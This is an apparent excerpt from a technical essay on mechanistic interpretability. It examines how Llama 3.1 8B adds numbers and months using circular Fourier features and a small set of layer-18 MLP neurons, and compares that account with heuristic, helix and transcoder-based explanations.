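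### Numbers as positions on circles

The sum turns out to have a circular representation after all, but the circles belong to ordinary numbers and not to months. On a circle with period $T$, the number $n$ has the position

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right).$$

Numbers that differ by a multiple of $T$ therefore share a position. These coordinates are called Fourier features. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on addition prompts to predict the two coordinates of the sum, and found clear signals for periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They also found the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 when they applied the same probes to questions about months in layer 18.

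Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. On a circle with a period of 10, the number 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. These angles add up to 504°, which is the same position as 144°, where 4 sits, so the circle gives the last digit of 14. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, an account of the same research by the company where much of the team works, describes the layer as solving one such problem for each circle in parallel.

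The periods also explain the strange answer of 114. This table gives the remainder of four numbers for each period:

| Period | 2 | 14 | 26 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| 50 | 2 | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| 100 | 2 | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| 12 (for comparison) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

On a circle of months, 2, 14 and 26 would share a point, because they all mean February. The circles the probes found separate these numbers, but 14 and 114 share a point on every circle, because 100 is a multiple of every period. The model confused numbers in this way in the patching experiments. The researchers suggest that it doesn't need to represent hundreds when working with months.

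The circles with shorter periods probably help the model avoid answers that are off by one. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on the circle with period 100, but they are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2. If the circle with period 100 were perfectly precise, the model would not need the shorter periods for sums below 100.

To test whether the model uses these circles, Goodfire changed the activation's coordinates on them. For "What is four months after March?", where the sum is 7, the researchers moved the activation to the positions for 6 on the chosen circles and expected the answer "June". This worked well on average for all the tasks, but they had to make the circles ten times larger than normal, and the results varied between questions. The intervention mostly failed for "three months after January". The experiment therefore shows that later layers can read the sum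 from these circles, but not that the circles are the only signal at their normal strength. Goodfire concedes that the account is incomplete for this reason.

### The 28 neurons

To find out what writes to these circles, Feucht and colleagues looked at the MLP in layer 18. For each neuron they calculated how much of the vector it writes lies in the subspace for the sum:

$$\omega = \frac{\lVert R^T w_u\rVert}{\lVert w_u\rVert}.$$

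Here $w_u$ is the vector that neuron $u$ writes, and the columns of $R$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. The score is 1 if the neuron writes only to this subspace and 0 if it writes nothing there. With a threshold of 0.4, chosen by eye, they found 28 neurons for addition, about 0.2% of the 14,336 in the layer. The same procedure gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28 except one of the neurons for hours.

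They then ran two opposite tests, setting either these 28 neurons or all the others in the layer to 0:

| Task | Normal accuracy | 28 neurons removed | All others in the layer removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 24.1% | 86.4% | 0.5% |
| Months, adding 1 to 12 | 81.3% | 36.8% | 77.8% | 8.3% |
| Weekdays, adding 1 to 7 | 91.8% | 40.8% | 89.8% | 14.3% |
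| Hours, adding 1 to 24 | 93.1% | 50.7% | 80.6% | 4.2% |

The second test is more impressive because removing more than 14,000 neurons did much less harm than removing 28, so disturbing the layer can't alone explain the damage from removing the 28. The model therefore uses the same machinery to add in the months question as in plain addition, which is evidence against a separate circuit for each task. But accuracy stayed well above guessing without the 28 neurons, so other parts of the model must be able to supply some of the answer. The researchers also suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods, since plain addition suffered mostly on large numbers when only the 28 remained.

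The neurons fall into groups by period. A neuron with period 10, for example, has similar activations for sums that differ by 10, and it writes to the circle with period 10. Each neuron writes along a fixed direction, so it takes a group of them to produce the right position on the circle. Each neuron's activation scales its vector, and the sum of the group's vectors points to that position.

Adding angles requires multiplication, as the formula for the cosine of a sum shows:

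$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y.$$

Each gated neuron in this MLP can multiply its two readings of the input. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting value and the other mainly on the number to add. For example, neuron 8887's first reading is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and its second is strong when the number to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The researchers think this helps the model combine the two numbers. The hypothesis is reasonable, although SiLU makes the product only approximate, and both readings depend on both numbers in the other 11 neurons.

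The most specific result came from removing just two neurons, both with period 2. One is active when an even and an odd number make an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers make an even sum. Without them, the model shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity. The neurons' description predicted this mistake, and removing them was enough to produce it without any amplification.

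### The same neurons in transcoders

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* used this case to check what a transcoder adds to an existing neuron-level explanation. It selected latents from three transcoders for the same layer, using the same score and threshold as for the neurons. This gave between 48 and 87 latents per transcoder, with the same set of periods. Most of them closely matched one of the 28 neurons.

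In the transcoder with 87 selected latents, 63 wrote in nearly the same direction as a neuron and 24 were less similar. The researchers subtracted the latents' contributions from the output of the original MLP:

| Contributions removed | Addition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| Only the 63 that match a neuron | 75.2% |
| Only the 24 others | No noticeable change |

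The paper's main text attributes the fall in accuracy to 30.6% to the latents that match neurons, but its appendix gives that figure for all 87 latents. Removing only the 63 matching latents lowered accuracy by 19 points. Reversing the sign of their contributions instead had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 43.7%. The matching latents therefore have a causal effect, but they don't account for most of the fall to 30.6% by themselves.

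The paper dismisses the other 24 latents as artefacts of incomplete training because removing them alone had no effect. But in the appendix, removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by another 45 points, which suggests they do matter. This drop is even stranger because only 10 of the 24 were ever active on addition prompts. The pattern resembles the redundant pair of heads described earlier.

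The circular representation may explain the redundancy. The angle on a circle determines the number, so a signal at half its normal strength still encodes the right answer. If both groups of latents contribute to the same angles, removing one would weaken the signal without changing the number. The model would fail only when too little signal remained. The researchers could test this by measuring the angles after each removal.

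Even the result for all 87 is only partly independent confirmation. The researchers chose both the neurons and the latents because they write to a subspace known to control the sum. Removing most of what the MLP writes there should therefore do damage in either case. The match between individual latents and neurons is more informative. On addition prompts, the activations of the 63 latents had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of their matching neurons, so the transcoder mostly recovered units the model already had.

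### Other accounts of addition

By contrast, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the four models they studied do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of a single algorithm. One of the four is Llama 3 8B, a close relative of Llama 3.1 8B. Each heuristic is a neuron that responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and promotes answers that fit it. For "226 − 68 =", one neuron is active because the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to other patterns. Each promotes 158 slightly, and together they make it the most likely answer.

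They found that about 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough for good performance on each of the four basic operations, and an automatic test assigned 91% of these neurons to at least one type of heuristic. To test the labels, they removed all the neurons of one type at a time. Accuracy started at about 95% and fell by an average of 29 points on prompts where the heuristic applied, and by less on the others. They also removed neurons chosen by looking up which heuristics applied to a particular prompt. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other heuristics.

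This account overlaps with the one based on circles more than its name suggests. Some of the heuristics are periodic, such as "the first number is even", and a neuron with period 5 would probably count as a heuristic for sums with a certain remainder when divided by 5. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use Fourier features but consider them only part of the mechanism. This is a fair point, because their account covers four operations and 16 layers, whereas the 28 neurons come from one layer and perform one operation.

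For layer 18, however, the circles explain more. A list of heuristics for arithmetic prompts gives no reason to expect that the same neurons would work out months, or that a sum of 14 would turn into 114. The circles also explain why the neurons' contributions should add up to the right answer, which the list doesn't. One could test how much of the list reduces to circles by checking whether the neuron for results between 150 and 180 is also active for results between 50 and 80, as it should be if it belongs to a circle with period 100. If it isn't, the model does have a rule for that range.

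Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Feucht and colleagues build on, describe GPT-J's representations of numbers as lying on a helix. A helix combines circles with a straight direction, along which larger numbers lie further. The circles are the same kind as in Llama, and the straight direction would distinguish 14 from 114, which have the same position on every circle. I would therefore treat the helix and the circles as one type of representation, described with and without its straight part.

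Other researchers explain addition in terms of digits. Quirke and Barez found that a small transformer trained only on addition computed each digit in a separate stream. The circle with period 10 also tracks the last digit. But digit-by-digit addition has to carry a 1 when a sum such as 6 + 8 exceeds 9, and addition on circles doesn't, because the larger circles add the whole numbers independently. The method a model learns may depend on how it splits numbers into tokens. Llama 3 treats every number up to 999 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that read one digit at a time may work differently.

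Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues combine both ideas in their account of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their attribution graph for 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum, while another uses latents that work like entries in a lookup table, such as "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5". The first path resembles the large circles or the straight part of a helix, and the lookup table plays the same role as the circle with period 10.

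These lookup entries may partly be an artefact of the method. Cross-layer transcoders tend to be biased towards such tables, so a transcoder might represent addition on a circle as a table of digit pairs. But Haiku may also contain neurons that act as lookup entries. Settling this would require studying Haiku's own neurons, as was done for layer 18 of Llama.

Differences between models can't explain all the disagreement, because the studies of late MLPs, heuristics and helices all include GPT-J. For GPT-J and the Llama models, researchers are most likely describing overlapping parts of one mechanism in different units: whole layers, neurons that follow rules, or directions that form circles. Haiku might have the same mechanism, but the evidence doesn't establish that. The small transformer that adds digit by digit probably has a different mechanism.

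### Which of the four claims hold

Claim 1, that the component matters, holds for the layer-18 MLP, because removing 28 of its neurons greatly reduces the model's accuracy. Claim 2, that the activation carries the concept, also holds. Probes trained only on addition prompts could decode the sum on questions about months, and the patches recovered 14 from a prompt that does not contain that number.

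There is also good evidence for claim 3, that the model uses this feature to choose the answer. When the researchers moved the sum from an addition prompt to a months question, the model gave the month that the two-step account predicts. The evidence is better for the sum as a whole than for each separate circle, because the researchers had to enlarge the circles so much. The circle with period 2 is an exception because of the experiment with its two neurons.

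Testing claim 4, that the MLP computes the sum, requires an intervention on the MLP's input. Feucht and colleagues' search for the starting month comes close to such a test, although they did not present it as one. In one example, they patch the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". The correct answer for the new combination is December, two months after October.

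Patches of this kind just before the MLP gave the right new answer 93% of the time, so something after that point must have combined the new month with the old number. If an earlier layer had already computed the sum, as in the copying model, the patched run could only have passed on the first question's sum, 16 (April), or the second's, 6 (June), and neither would produce December.

Patching the starting month just after the MLP had a success rate about 80 percentage points lower than patching it before the MLP, even with a new subspace trained for that position. This is evidence against the gating model, in which the MLP passes on the month and a later layer does the adding, because patching after the MLP should then work too. The two results together make a strong case that this MLP does most of the adding for months.

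The case is weaker for plain addition. Before the MLP, the researchers could change one of the two numbers separately only 62–64% of the time, and their probes began to detect the circles of the sum around layer 15. Earlier layers therefore probably begin the addition, and layer 18 may partly be completing or strengthening it.

To attribute the months computation to the 28 neurons, researchers would need to run the same test as for a transcoder latent. They would change the starting month only at the MLP's input, then cancel the resulting change in the 28 neurons.

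None of this explains how the model gets from 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues leave that step to future work, although the model makes many of its mistakes there.
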